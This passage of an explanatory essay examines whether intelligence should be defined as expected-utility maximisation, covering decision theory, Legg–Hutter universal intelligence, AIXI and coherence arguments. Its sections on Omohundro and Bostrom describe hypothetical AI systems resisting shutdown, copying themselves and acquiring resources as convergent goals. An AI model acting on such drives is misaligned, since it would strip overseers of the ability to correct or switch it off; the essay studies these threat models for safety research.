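# Should intelligence be defined more broadly than optimal rational behaviour, and would a broader definition help AI safety?

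## What is optimal rational behaviour, and why did AI safety start from it?

AI safety is the study of how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm and how people might prevent it. Researchers worked out much of its theory before the systems they worried about existed, so they needed a general description of an intelligent machine to reason from. Most of them took one from economics, where a rational person chooses well given what they want and believe. In the version for machines, called the rational-agent account, a system is more intelligent the closer its behaviour is to that of an ideal chooser, who always takes the option with the best average result. Critics find this account too narrow. Some would also include how much a system learns from little experience or how well it copes with limited time and memory, and others would include whether it can judge which goals are worth having.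 The case for any of these additions depends partly on how the narrower account already helps safety researchers.

### Agents, utilities and a small choice

An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions. The term is very wide: Stuart Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, applies it to humans, robots, corporations and thermostats. An agent's policy is the rule by which it turns what it has observed into an action. A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. To get the expected utility of an option, multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results:

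EU = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + …

An expected-utility maximiser is an agent that always picks the option for which this sum is highest.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses an example to show how utilities can be derived from preferences. A traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We assign Amsterdam a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1. To find Bangkok's utility, we offer her a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam and adjust the odds until she is indifferent between the lottery and a certain trip to Bangkok. If that happens when Cardiff has a 3/4 chance, Bangkok's utility is 3/4, because 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4. If she then holds a ticket to Bangkok and someone offers to swap it for a 60% chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam otherwise, the swap has an expected utility of 0.6, so a maximiser refuses. She accepts at 80%, and her policy for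 such offers is to swap whenever the chance of Cardiff is above 75%.

The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If Amsterdam were 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok would be 4 and she would make the same choices. Only the relative sizes of the gaps are meaningful, so utility is an interval scale, like temperature in Celsius. An outcome therefore has no absolute utility, and we can't compare one person's utilities with another's without further assumptions. Two travellers might both put Bangkok at 3/4 even if one would love to go to Cardiff and the other only dislikes it less than the other two cities.

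### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The example took for granted that the traveller values a lottery by its expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 what it takes to justify that assumption. They began with preferences alone, including preferences between lotteries, and laid down four axioms:

- Completeness. Given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
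- Transitivity. If it likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then it likes C at least as much as A.
- Continuity. If B lies between A and C in its preferences, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
- Independence. If it likes B at least as much as A, it still does when someone mixes each of them, in the same proportion, with a third option C.

Continuity rules out an outcome so bad that the agent would refuse every gamble containing it, however small its chance. Most people would cross a road to pick up a $10 note, even though crossing carries a very small chance of death and many people think they would never risk their lives for $10.

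According to the theorem, if the set of outcomes is finite, an agent's preferences obey all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function for which the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. That function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. Ten years later the statistician Leonard Savage proved a similar result for cases in which the agent isn't given the probabilities. He derived both a utility function and probabilities from a richer set of axioms, and these can be read as the agent's desires and beliefs, respectively.

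These results show that one can represent a consistent agent as a maximiser, whether or not it calculates utilities internally. Several philosophers have pointed out that the probabilities and utilities derived from Savage's theorem need not match the agent's real beliefs and desires (recorded in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*). The axioms also allow an agent to want anything, as long as its wants are consistent with one another.

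People often violate independence, and not only through carelessness. The French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known case in 1953. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy version, someone draws one ticket out of 100. The first choice is between $2,400 for certain and a gamble in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Many people take the certain money. The second choice is between a gamble in which 34 tickets pay $2,400 and one in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, with the rest paying nothing. Many of the same people now choose the $2,500 gamble. No utility function fits both choices. If the utility of nothing is 0, the first choice implies that 0.34 × u($2,400) is greater than 0.33 × u($2,500), because the 66 tickets that pay $2,400 under both options cancel out. The second choice implies the reverse. Yet people can give a sensible-sounding reason for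 their choices, which is that only the first gamble risks leaving them with nothing when they could have had a certain $2,400.

### From economics to AI

Russell traces the idea back to Aristotle, who separated choosing well from having good goals when he wrote that "We deliberate not about ends, but about means". In 1662, Antoine Arnauld added uncertainty by proposing that people should maximise the expected value of the outcome. In 1738, Daniel Bernoulli replaced money with utility, a measure of what the money is worth to the person who has it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern put these ideas into axioms in 1944.

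When AI began as a field in the 1940s and 1950s, some of its founders wanted to imitate human thought. According to Russell, the field instead settled on rationality, the idea that a machine is intelligent to the extent that we can expect its actions to achieve its objectives. He calls this the standard model. Route planning is one example. A programmer supplies a goal and a number for each step, such as its travel time, and the program finds the path with the lowest total. Reinforcement learning also fits the model. A system learns, by trial and error, a policy that earns as much reward as possible over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. Control engineers, statisticians and economists work in much the same way, which helps explain why the model felt natural to AI researchers.

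Russell, one of the standard model's best-known critics, thinks it is unworkable as a basis for further progress. People can seldom write down their objectives completely and correctly, and a capable machine that pursues a badly written objective may do a great deal of damage. He keeps the model's picture of rationality, so the machine he proposes still maximises expected utility, but its only aim is to satisfy human preferences. It starts out uncertain what those preferences are and learns about them from human behaviour. This uncertainty gives it some reason to let a human switch it off, because the human's decision is evidence about the preferences it is supposed to serve.

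### Predicting machines that nobody has built

Safety theorists had a more specific use for the account. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, Omohundro (2007) asked whether anyone could predict the behaviour of a system that had rewritten itself over many generations. No such system existed to observe, and its design would be unknown. He argued that self-improvement would push every such system towards the same architecture, the one in von Neumann's economics. If he is right, a theorist can work out something about the system without knowing its design.

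*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. The robot can't win games once it is switched off, so being switched off scores very badly by its own measure, and a sufficiently capable robot would act to prevent it. It would also try to get more computing power to improve its play, and it would copy itself to other machines. These tendencies follow from the goal together with competent planning, without any built-in survival instinct or greed, whether the robot runs on neural networks or theorem provers. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) says they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", so Omohundro did not claim they were inevitable.

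In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom turned this style of reasoning into two general claims. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal the agent values for its own sake. By intelligence he means roughly instrumental rationality, which is skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. On that definition the thesis is hard to deny, since one can search for good plans in the service of any goal, including counting grains of sand. Bostrom allows small exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold complicated goals, and an intelligent system with a strong desire to be unintelligent may not stay intelligent for long. He also says that the thesis is about which combinations are possible, and that giving a machine a chosen goal might still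 be very hard. Some philosophers reject his definition of intelligence because they think real intelligence includes some grasp of which goals are worth having.

His other claim is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue convergent instrumental goals, which are intermediate aims that help with most final goals. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, improving one's own thinking, better technology and acquiring resources. Even a modest final goal can lead an agent to acquire resources if it maximises expected utility. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it can keep raising the probability that there are exactly 32 by using more equipment to check again, and it has no reason to stop unless something else offers higher expected utility. He cautions that an observer may be able to predict that an agent will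 seek resources without having any idea how it will do so.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) tests how much the argument can predict. Tarsney represents ignorance about a machine's goals as a utility function drawn at random, with no outcome favoured in advance, and asks what most such functions would lead an agent to do. He finds some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal. But he also proves that in many situations one cannot rank an agent's options by how much power they bring without knowing something about its goals, so the argument yields no predictions there. It is more predictive for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. The analysis assumes that agents maximise expected utility, which Tarsney describes as a substantive assumption, though the standard one in the AI safety literature. He doubts the usual argument for it, that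 training or competition would weed out agents that don't maximise expected utility.

### Four different questions

Disputes about the rational-agent account often go badly because people are answering different questions. At least four are in play:

- How do capable systems in fact behave? Observation and experiment can settle this, now that there are capable systems to study.
- How ought an agent to choose? This is the home ground of decision theory. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, expected utility is a theory of how people should decide, although classical economists often used it to describe how they do.
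- What should the word "intelligence" mean? Nobody can discover the answer in a laboratory, though some choices of meaning are more useful than others.
- What should safety researchers measure? That depends on which harms they fear and which tests they can run.

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. Allais's problem is good evidence of how people choose, but not of whether they are wrong to choose that way. Omohundro moves from how an agent should choose to how it will behave when he argues that a self-improving system would find and remove its own inconsistencies, and so end up behaving as the theory prescribes. That step needs a separate argument, which is disputed. Bostrom moves from predicting behaviour to defining "intelligence". He uses the word to mean instrumental rationality because he considers that the most relevant concept for working out what different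 systems would do. This reason is practical, and it would no longer hold if another concept predicted behaviour better. As for measurement, a researcher could fully accept the rational-agent definition and still work only on testing whether a model can help someone make a weapon.

### How to judge a definition

Without a standard, the answer to the third question is a matter of taste. The usual standard comes from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who faced a similar confusion over the word "probability". He called the task explication and defined it in 1950 as "transforming a given more or less inexact concept into an exact one" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). He thought an explication could be more or less satisfactory, but not right or wrong, and he gave four tests for judging one. *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2019) adapted these tests to definitions of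 AI, and *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) applied them to six definitions of intelligence meant to cover both humans and machines.

The first test is similarity. The new concept should fit most, but not necessarily all, of the cases in which people already used the old one. Zoologists, for example, gained by no longer classing whales as fish. But defining intelligence as speed over 100 metres, Chen's example, would replace the concept with an unrelated one. Exactness requires rules of use clear enough to connect the concept with the rest of science. A dictionary definition that relies on "understand" and "learn well" fails this test because those words are as vague as "intelligence". A concept is fruitful if it appears in many general laws. Simplicity matters least, and Carnap used it mainly to choose between concepts that did about equally well on the other tests.

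The tests can conflict. Speed at solving 1,000 equations would be an exact and simple measure of intelligence, but far from what anyone means by the word. Fruitfulness also depends on what the laws are for. Carnap had the growth of science in mind. In AI safety, the useful laws connect a system's intelligence, however defined, with what it will do and what damage it could cause, so a fruitful definition helps people predict and prevent harm. A definition could be very useful to psychologists without doing this.

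Carnap also sorted scientific concepts into three kinds. Classificatory concepts put things into separate classes, such as metal and non-metal. Comparative concepts, such as "warmer", put things in order, and quantitative concepts, such as temperature, assign them numbers. He thought quantitative concepts were usually the most fruitful, because they can appear in so many laws, but there were exceptions. Some psychologists had defined quantities by exact descriptions of tests, then abandoned the concepts after finding no laws that linked the scores to anything else.

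By itself, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem separates agents whose preferences obey the four axioms from those whose preferences do not, but it does not rank agents by ability. Its utilities form an interval scale, but that scale measures only how strongly an agent prefers one outcome to another. A beginner and a grandmaster can have equally consistent preferences about winning, drawing and losing at chess, so satisfying the axioms does not show which one plays better. To call one agent more intelligent than another, the rational-agent account needs a way to score how well agents do across many situations. The best-known proposal is Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's universal intelligence.

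## How does the theory of optimal agents measure and rank intelligence?

Scoring agents across many situations requires deciding which situations to include, how to judge success in each, and how much each should count. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) tried to make these decisions without favouring humans or any particular kind of machine. They condensed definitions of intelligence from psychologists and other experts into one phrase, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then expressed each part of it mathematically.

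### Building the formula

In each round, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the environment tosses two coins and the agent earns a reward if it guesses the number of heads. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to always guess one head, which is right half the time. If they are biased, a good agent detects the bias after some rounds and changes its guess.

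The reward takes the place of a goal. A trainer can use treats to teach a dog a task that nobody could explain to it. Similarly, a tester can set an agent almost any goal by writing an environment that rewards the agent for achieving it. An agent that pursues something other than the reward scores badly, however capable it is.

The success of a policy π in an environment μ is V(π, μ), the total reward that the policy can expect to collect there. Which agent does better can depend on how long they run. Suppose one agent soon finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round, while another spends 80 rounds exploring, at an average of 0.2, and earns 1.0 per round from then on. After 100 rounds the quick agent has about 90 and the explorer 36, but after 1,000 rounds the explorer is ahead. Any fixed rate for discounting later rewards would favour one of them. Legg and Hutter avoid choosing a rate by admitting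 only environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1, so each environment itself determines how much early and late rewards count.

They include every such environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. These environments can still behave randomly. For example, a short program can state the odds of a series of coin tosses, even though nobody can predict the results. No one could test an agent on a computer in the environments they exclude. The remaining set is still infinite, so they can't weight every environment equally, because infinitely many equal weights can't add up to a finite total.

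Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, most people asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but its next value is 58. In an intelligence test, 10 is the correct answer because the rule behind it is simpler. If expecting simple patterns is part of being intelligent, a good test should, on average, reward agents for expecting them.

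To measure simplicity they use Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given string of symbols. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. A typical random string of that length has high complexity, since no program much shorter than the string itself will produce it. The complexity K(μ) of an environment is the length of the shortest program that specifies it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, because a bit has two possible values, so an environment of complexity K has weight 2^(−K). The full score, universal intelligence, is

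Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all the environments in the set. The weights together come to no more than 1, so no agent can score above 1.

This score depends far more on breadth than on excellence at one task. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, because chess is a single environment with a fairly long description and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after each observation scores higher. A version that also remembers its own previous action scores higher still, because it can learn to alternate between two actions in an environment that rewards alternation. A version that looks two steps ahead will give up a small reward now for a larger one next.

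The weights depend on an environment's complexity, which is different from its difficulty. An environment with a very long description can still be easy, for instance if it gives the full reward whatever the agent does. The score also accounts for luck. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who offers a player $10 notes, one at a time. The player gets each note by saying "yes" but doesn't know that saying "yes" in round 13 means being shot. A dim player who hasn't spotted the pattern may say "no" and survive, but "yes" was still the more intelligent answer given what anyone could have known. The sensible player scores higher across all environments, because the obvious pattern continues in enough of the simple ones.

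### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

Legg and Hutter derived their formula from an earlier theory of the best possible agent. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, calls this agent AIXI. At each step it considers every program q that might be generating its environment and that fits everything it has seen so far. It gives each program a weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits. It then looks for the policy p that maximises

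Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) × V(p, q)

and takes that policy's next action. When the next observation arrives, AIXI discards the programs that predicted something else and starts again.

AIXI is therefore an expected-utility maximiser whose utility is reward and whose beliefs come from Occam's razor. Von Neumann, Morgenstern and Savage did not specify what a rational agent should believe before it has any evidence. Hutter's theory does, and without those starting beliefs we could not use the rational-agent account to predict which of two agents will do better in a world unfamiliar to both.

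No computer can run AIXI. Finding the shortest program for a given string is already impossible in general, and *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that AIXI's choices are not even limit computable. A quantity is limit computable if a program can keep revising its estimate and eventually settle on the right value, even if no one can tell when it has done so. An agent whose expected reward falls short of AIXI's by no more than some small fixed amount can be limit computable.

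Legg and Hutter accept that their score is uncomputable too, and they separate defining a thing from testing for it. For example, mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no pattern, but nobody can check for every pattern, so statisticians run a limited set of tests. If those tests were the definition, a sequence built to pass them would count as random even if it had an obvious pattern. Similarly, one could estimate an agent's universal intelligence by running it in randomly generated environments.

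### Hutter's two orderings

Hutter ranked agents directly before the theory had a score for intelligence. In his intelligence order relation, policy p is at least as intelligent as policy p′ if p has at least as much expected future reward as p′ after every possible history of actions and observations. The expectation uses AIXI's weights, so AIXI ranks highest.

Suppose one program plays better chess from opening positions and another plays better from endgames. Each has the higher expected reward after some histories, so neither ranks above the other under this comparison. The relation is therefore a partial order, in which some pairs of agents have no ranking. Universal intelligence removes those gaps by adding up expected reward from the start of each environment, which gives every agent one number. A single number is more convenient, but it doesn't show that the agents are good at different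 things.

The expected rewards in this relation are as uncomputable as AIXI, so Hutter also proposed an order based on programs' own estimates of their expected reward. Each program must output its estimate along with each action, and he admits only programs that can be formally proved never to overestimate. One program is then "effectively" at least as intelligent as another if its estimate is at least as high after every history.

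Hutter designed an agent, AIXItl, that ranks highest in this second order. The t and l are limits on computing time and program length. AIXItl first searches all proofs up to a chosen length and keeps each program that fits within the limits and is proven never to overestimate its own expected reward. At every step, it runs all of these programs and follows the one with the highest estimate. Hutter proved that AIXItl ranks at least as high as any program it could have kept. Each step takes computing time proportional to t × 2^l, so with programs of up to 100 bits, AIXItl would need about 10³⁰ times as long as a single program.

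Ranking by claims can also mislead. A program that would earn 0.9 but can only justify a claim of 0.5 ranks below one that would earn 0.6 and can justify all of it. Hutter recognised that some programs might produce good actions quickly but need an unreasonably long time to justify them, though he doubted that, above a certain level of complexity, choosing well could be wholly separate from some kind of justification.

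### How another machine can reverse the ranking

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. In the theory, a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, takes the place of the language. Legg and Hutter call the machine they use to measure program length the reference machine. The choice of reference machine can determine which agent ranks higher, as a case with only three environments shows.

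| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward of agent A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Expected reward of agent B | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Length and weight on one machine | 1 bit, 1/2 | 2 bits, 1/4 | 3 bits, 1/8 |
| Length and weight on another machine | 3 bits, 1/8 | 2 bits, 1/4 | 1 bit, 1/2 |

On the first machine, A scores 0.9 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 1/4 + 0.2 × 1/8 = 0.525, and B scores 0.4 × 1/2 + 0.8 × 1/4 + 0.8 × 1/8 = 0.5, so A ranks as more intelligent. On the second machine, A scores 0.2625 and B scores 0.65, so B ranks as more intelligent, even though neither agent has changed.

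A well-known theorem limits how much the weights can change when the universal machine changes, but the ranking can still reverse. Any universal machine can run another's programs if it first loads a translator, so changing machines can lengthen the shortest programs by at most the length of that translator. The weights therefore change by at most a fixed factor. In the table, the ranking reverses even though no length changes by more than two bits and no weight by more than a factor of four.

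The theorem is enough to protect a predictor from a poor starting point. The predictor makes a limited number of extra mistakes and then recovers, because it sees what happens next whatever it predicted. An agent, however, sees only the results of the actions it takes. If it starts out convinced that some action would be disastrous, it never tries that action and so never finds out that it was wrong.

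Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, used this difference in a proof. They take any computable policy, such as always pressing the left button, and describe an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows it. If the agent ever deviates, its reward drops to zero permanently. They then choose a reference machine that gives this environment a very large weight. While AIXI keeps pressing the left button, it sees only what it would see in a normal world, so its belief in the punishment never weakens.

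Leike and Hutter's construction has an adjustable threshold, which we can set at 0.1 on a scale where the best possible future is worth 1. AIXI then stays about 91% confident that deviating from pressing the left button would bring zero reward for ever. Even if deviating would be perfect in the remaining 9% of cases, its expected value is no more than about 0.09. AIXI therefore keeps pressing the left button as long as it expects more than 0.1 from doing so. Leike and Hutter call the starting weights that lead to this behaviour a dogmatic prior.

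An AIXI built on one machine can therefore score arbitrarily close to the minimum when measured on another. Any computable policy, even one that always presses the left button, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that the Legg–Hutter score is entirely subjective. They also describe an "indifference prior" for agents with a limited lifespan, under which every policy is equally good. That example is more contrived, since the machine has no programs shorter than the agent's lifetime and the effect disappears if the agent lives longer.

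Legg and Hutter conceded in 2007 that changing the reference machine could change the ranking of agents, so they proposed allowing only simple reference machines. They expected the choice among these to matter little for highly intelligent agents, and reported that it barely affected the order of the simple learners they had compared. This is a reasonable reply to the dogmatic prior, which requires a machine designed to produce it. But the reply is incomplete because there is no agreed way to identify the simplest or most natural machine. Legg and Hutter acknowledged this problem, and Leike and Hutter still saw no solution in sight in 2015.

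### Is there a best agent at all?

The problem with reference machines discredits the intelligence score, but not the idea that an agent with given beliefs and a given utility function has a best action. Von Neumann and Morgenstern claimed only the latter. Hutter went further and argued that AIXI was the most intelligent unbiased agent possible in a world it knew nothing about except that a computer could simulate it.

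One of Hutter's examples counts against reading this claim too strongly. In one environment, choosing 0 as the first action leads to full reward forever and choosing 1 leads to none. In another, the outcomes are reversed. Whichever action an agent takes first, it gets no reward in one of the two environments, so no policy is best in both, however they are weighted. "Optimal" therefore has to mean optimal for a particular environment, or on average given some set of weights.

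Hutter also had a weaker standard, called Pareto optimality. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. AIXI meets this standard, but Leike and Hutter proved that every policy does when all computable environments are considered. Roughly, for any policy there is some environment that rewards exactly what that policy does, so no other policy can do as well in every environment. Since even acting at random is Pareto optimal, meeting the standard doesn't support the claim that AIXI is the most intelligent agent.

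One of the two remaining defences is that AIXI is optimal by construction, because it makes the best use of its starting weights. Hutter compares it to the standard solution for a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown odds, which is to assume at the start that all odds are equally likely and then maximise expected winnings. Many statisticians call this solution optimal even though it depends on that assumption. The comparison is fair, but accepting it means giving up the claim that AIXI is unbiased, because someone still has to choose the weights.

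The other defence is to change the agent. AIXI explores only when it expects exploring to increase its reward, so it can keep a false belief. In *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (2010), Orseau proved that AIXI can remain suboptimal for this reason. Leike and Hutter suggest adding a drive to explore, or making the agent optimistic about actions it has not tried. The agent BayesExp combines AIXI's planning with a search for knowledge, and it meets a standard called weak asymptotic optimality. This means that in every computable environment, the gap between the reward the agent can expect and the most it could still get from its current position, averaged over time, shrinks towards zero. Leike and Hutter (2017) described weak asymptotic optimality as the only known nontrivial objective standard for such general agents.

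The standard does not depend on the reference machine, which fixes part of the problem, but it is still a poor measure of intelligence. An agent either meets it or doesn't, so it cannot rank two agents that both do, and it does not measure how long learning takes. It also compares an agent only with the best that could be done "from its current position". If an agent's exploration has led it into permanent zero reward, its gap is zero because nothing could do better from there. Most safety researchers would count that irreversible mistake heavily against the agent.

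### Should simple environments count for more?

Even if researchers agreed on a reference machine, they would still have to justify giving simple environments more weight. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) welcome the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in a wide range of environments, but they reject the appeal to Occam's razor. They argue that the word "simplicity" is vague and that people interpret it very differently. They also know of no serious reason to believe that simple environments are more likely to be real than complex ones. Simplicity and complexity coexist in nature, where a few kinds of particle make up planets and a few kinds of molecule make up animals. Machine learning researchers have good arguments for simple models, but Dominitz and Manski point out that these arguments concern the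 amount of computation and how well a model performs on new data, and give no reason to think that the world itself is simple.

In Dominitz and Manski's terms, the Legg–Hutter score is one case of Bayesian decision theory, which means maximising expected utility using one's own probabilities. An agent could instead use maximin, which means choosing the option with the best worst-case outcome. It could also use minimax regret, which means choosing the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best available option is smallest. No theorem shows that one of these methods is more intelligent than the others.

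In the three-environment case, agent A's worst reward is 0.2 and B's is 0.4, so maximin ranks B higher. Minimax regret also ranks B higher, because A falls short of B by 0.6 in environments 2 and 3, while B falls short of A by only 0.5 in environment 1. Neither calculation uses program lengths, and both results differ from the ranking given by the first reference machine. A weakness of minimax regret is that its ranking depends on which agents are compared. Adding a third agent that earns 1 in environment 1 and nothing elsewhere raises B's largest shortfall to 0.6, which ties it with A.

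Legg and Hutter can reply that some weighting is unavoidable. Maximin can't rank agents across all computable environments, because one of those environments gives no reward to any agent, so every agent's worst case is zero. Minimax regret can't rank agents that don't act at random. For each of them, some environment gives full reward for a different first action and none for the one it takes, so they all have the same maximum regret. Some preference for simplicity is also hard to avoid. Positive weights on an infinite list must shrink towards zero if their total is finite, and only finitely many environments have descriptions shorter than a given length, so very complex environments must each get little weight. But this argument doesn't show that every extra bit of description should halve the weight, or how to weight the environments that matter in practice, all of which come early in the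 list.

Dominitz and Manski would avoid the problem by not considering every computable environment. They think much of intelligence is working out which states of the world are realistic possibilities. A person can rule out too many states, and so be more certain than the evidence allows, or too few, and so ignore what people know. They admit that it is still difficult to decide what counts as "realistic". Their disagreement with Legg and Hutter is about more than how to weight possible worlds, because Legg and Hutter fix the set of worlds in advance, whereas Dominitz and Manski treat choosing that set as part of what an intelligent agent does. They mostly keep the idea of optimal choice. Once the set of possibilities is given, they would also reject any option that another option matches in every possible state and beats in at least one.

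### Letting environments vote

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (Alexander, 2019) also avoids the weighted sum, by comparing two agents through an election. Each environment counts as a vote for the agent that earns more reward in it, however small the difference. Alexander defends ignoring the size of the difference by pointing out that, for any environment, there is another that is identical except that all its rewards are 10,000 times larger, so the size of a win means little. His theory covers only agents and environments that involve no chance.

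Alexander objects that the Legg–Hutter score depends on the reference machine, and that environments with a complexity below 100 bits determine almost the whole score, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. Legg and Hutter would call this weighting towards simple environments the intended effect of Occam's razor. Both objections concern only the scoring, since Alexander keeps the principle that a more intelligent agent is one that earns more reward across environments.

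With three voters, B beats A by two votes to one. But majority votes can form a cycle. Suppose that in three environments agent C earns 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5, agent D earns 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1, and agent E earns 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. C beats D, D beats E, and E beats C, each in two environments out of three, so there is no ranking. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this kind of problem is general. With finitely many voters and at least three candidates, a method of combining rankings can respect unanimous preferences and compare any two candidates without regard to the others only if a single voter decides everything.

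Here a dictator would be an environment whose result settles every comparison between agents. Alexander shows why that would be a bad test of intelligence. For any agent, we could build a second one that replays the actions the first took in that environment and ignores everything it observes. Both agents would earn the same reward there, so the test would rate them as equally intelligent.

Arrow's theorem does not apply to infinitely many voters, and there are infinitely many environments. Alexander uses a mathematical object called an ultrafilter, which one can think of as a list of winning coalitions. It obeys four rules:

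- The empty coalition does not win.
- Adding members to a winning coalition leaves it winning.
- The members that two winning coalitions have in common also form a winning coalition.
- For any coalition, either it wins or the coalition of everyone else does.

One agent is more intelligent than another if the environments in which it earns more reward form a winning coalition. If no single environment is a winning coalition, there is no dictator, and mathematicians call the collection of winning coalitions a free ultrafilter.

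Alexander proves that this gives a complete order. For any two agents, either exactly one is more intelligent than the other or they are equally intelligent. The order is also transitive. If A beats B in one winning coalition and B beats C in another, then A beats C in every environment that the two coalitions share, and by the third rule those shared environments also form a winning coalition.

He also proves results about teams. In one, the team of A and B is an agent that waits for its first observation, which is a number, and then behaves like A if the number is even and like B if it is odd. If A is more intelligent than A′ and B is more intelligent than B′, then the team of A and B is more intelligent than the team of A′ and B′.

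This can fail when the size of rewards counts. Suppose half the weight falls on even environments and half on odd ones. A earns 0.4 in even environments and 0.9 in odd ones, and A′ earns 0.5 and 0.1. B earns 0.9 in even environments and 0.4 in odd ones, and B′ earns 0.1 and 0.5. A and B each average 0.65, while A′ and B′ each average 0.3. But if A and A′ act for their teams in even environments, and B and B′ in odd ones, the team of A and B earns 0.4 everywhere and the other team earns 0.5. Alexander's order avoids this because, by the fourth rule, either the even environments or the odd ones decide the result, and the other half has no effect. For the same reason, a team of this kind always ranks level with one of its members, which is not how people usually think of teamwork.

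Another result compares an agent that stops trying once it has earned a certain amount of reward with one that carries on. If rewards are never negative and a resting agent earns nothing, the agent that stops can never rank higher. Alexander noticed that the proof fails if rewards can be negative. Stopping early might then avoid a heavy loss, and which agent is more intelligent would depend on how much risk one is willing to take.

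The order is also partly arbitrary, because it depends on which ultrafilter one uses. Two ultrafilters can produce opposite rankings of the same pair of agents, just as two reference machines can. Alexander regards this as an advantage, because different choices might correspond to different kinds of intelligence. But nobody can make the choice in practice, since mathematicians have proved that free ultrafilters exist and that nobody can exhibit one. He admits that the Legg–Hutter score is easier to compute with than his own method. A real test can include only a finite number of environments, so Arrow's theorem applies again. Anyone who ranks actual systems must therefore decide how much each environment counts, accept that some pairs have no ranking, or give up one of Arrow's conditions.

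## Must a capable system act as if it maximised expected utility?

A machine could earn a high score on Legg and Hutter's measure without being a perfect maximiser. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem describes agents whose preferences obey its four axioms, but it leaves open whether capable machines will be among them. Omohundro thought they would, because an agent that breaks the axioms loses things it values. Safety theorists have developed his reasoning into what they call coherence arguments, which usually go like this:

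1. Someone can lead an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility through a series of choices that leaves it worse off by its own standards.
2. Sufficiently capable agents will avoid such choices.
3. So sufficiently capable agents will act as if they maximised expected utility.

AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) illustrates the first step with fruit. Suppose an agent prefers apples to pears, pears to quinces and quinces to apples. If it starts with an apple, it will pay a penny to swap it for a quince, another to swap the quince for a pear, and a third to swap the pear for an apple. It then has an apple again but has lost three pennies. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump. They call a strategy dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none.

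### Which theorem proves the first premise?

People often describe the first premise as a theorem. The philosopher Elliott Thornley reviewed the results they cite and concluded in 2023 that none of them proves it. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage don't involve losses. Dutch book arguments do show that anyone whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. But these arguments constrain only an agent's beliefs, so its preferences could still be circular.

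The complete class theorem comes closest to showing that a capable system must act as if it maximised expected utility. According to the theorem, a policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities that gives every possible circumstance a positive chance. But the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, which is what a coherence argument has to show.

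The remaining arguments are money pumps, one for each axiom. They rely on assumptions about how agents choose that could be false. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson worked out the fullest set of these arguments in a 2022 book. As *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains, he argues for completeness first and then uses it to argue for transitivity, continuity and independence. If the argument for completeness fails, the arguments for the other three axioms lose their support.

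### A money pump for incomplete preferences

An agent's preferences are incomplete if there are two options that it neither ranks nor regards as equally good. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. Making one option slightly better distinguishes a gap from indifference. Someone who is indifferent between two piles of ten $1 notes will take whichever pile gains an eleventh. But someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose if a dollar is added to the egg.

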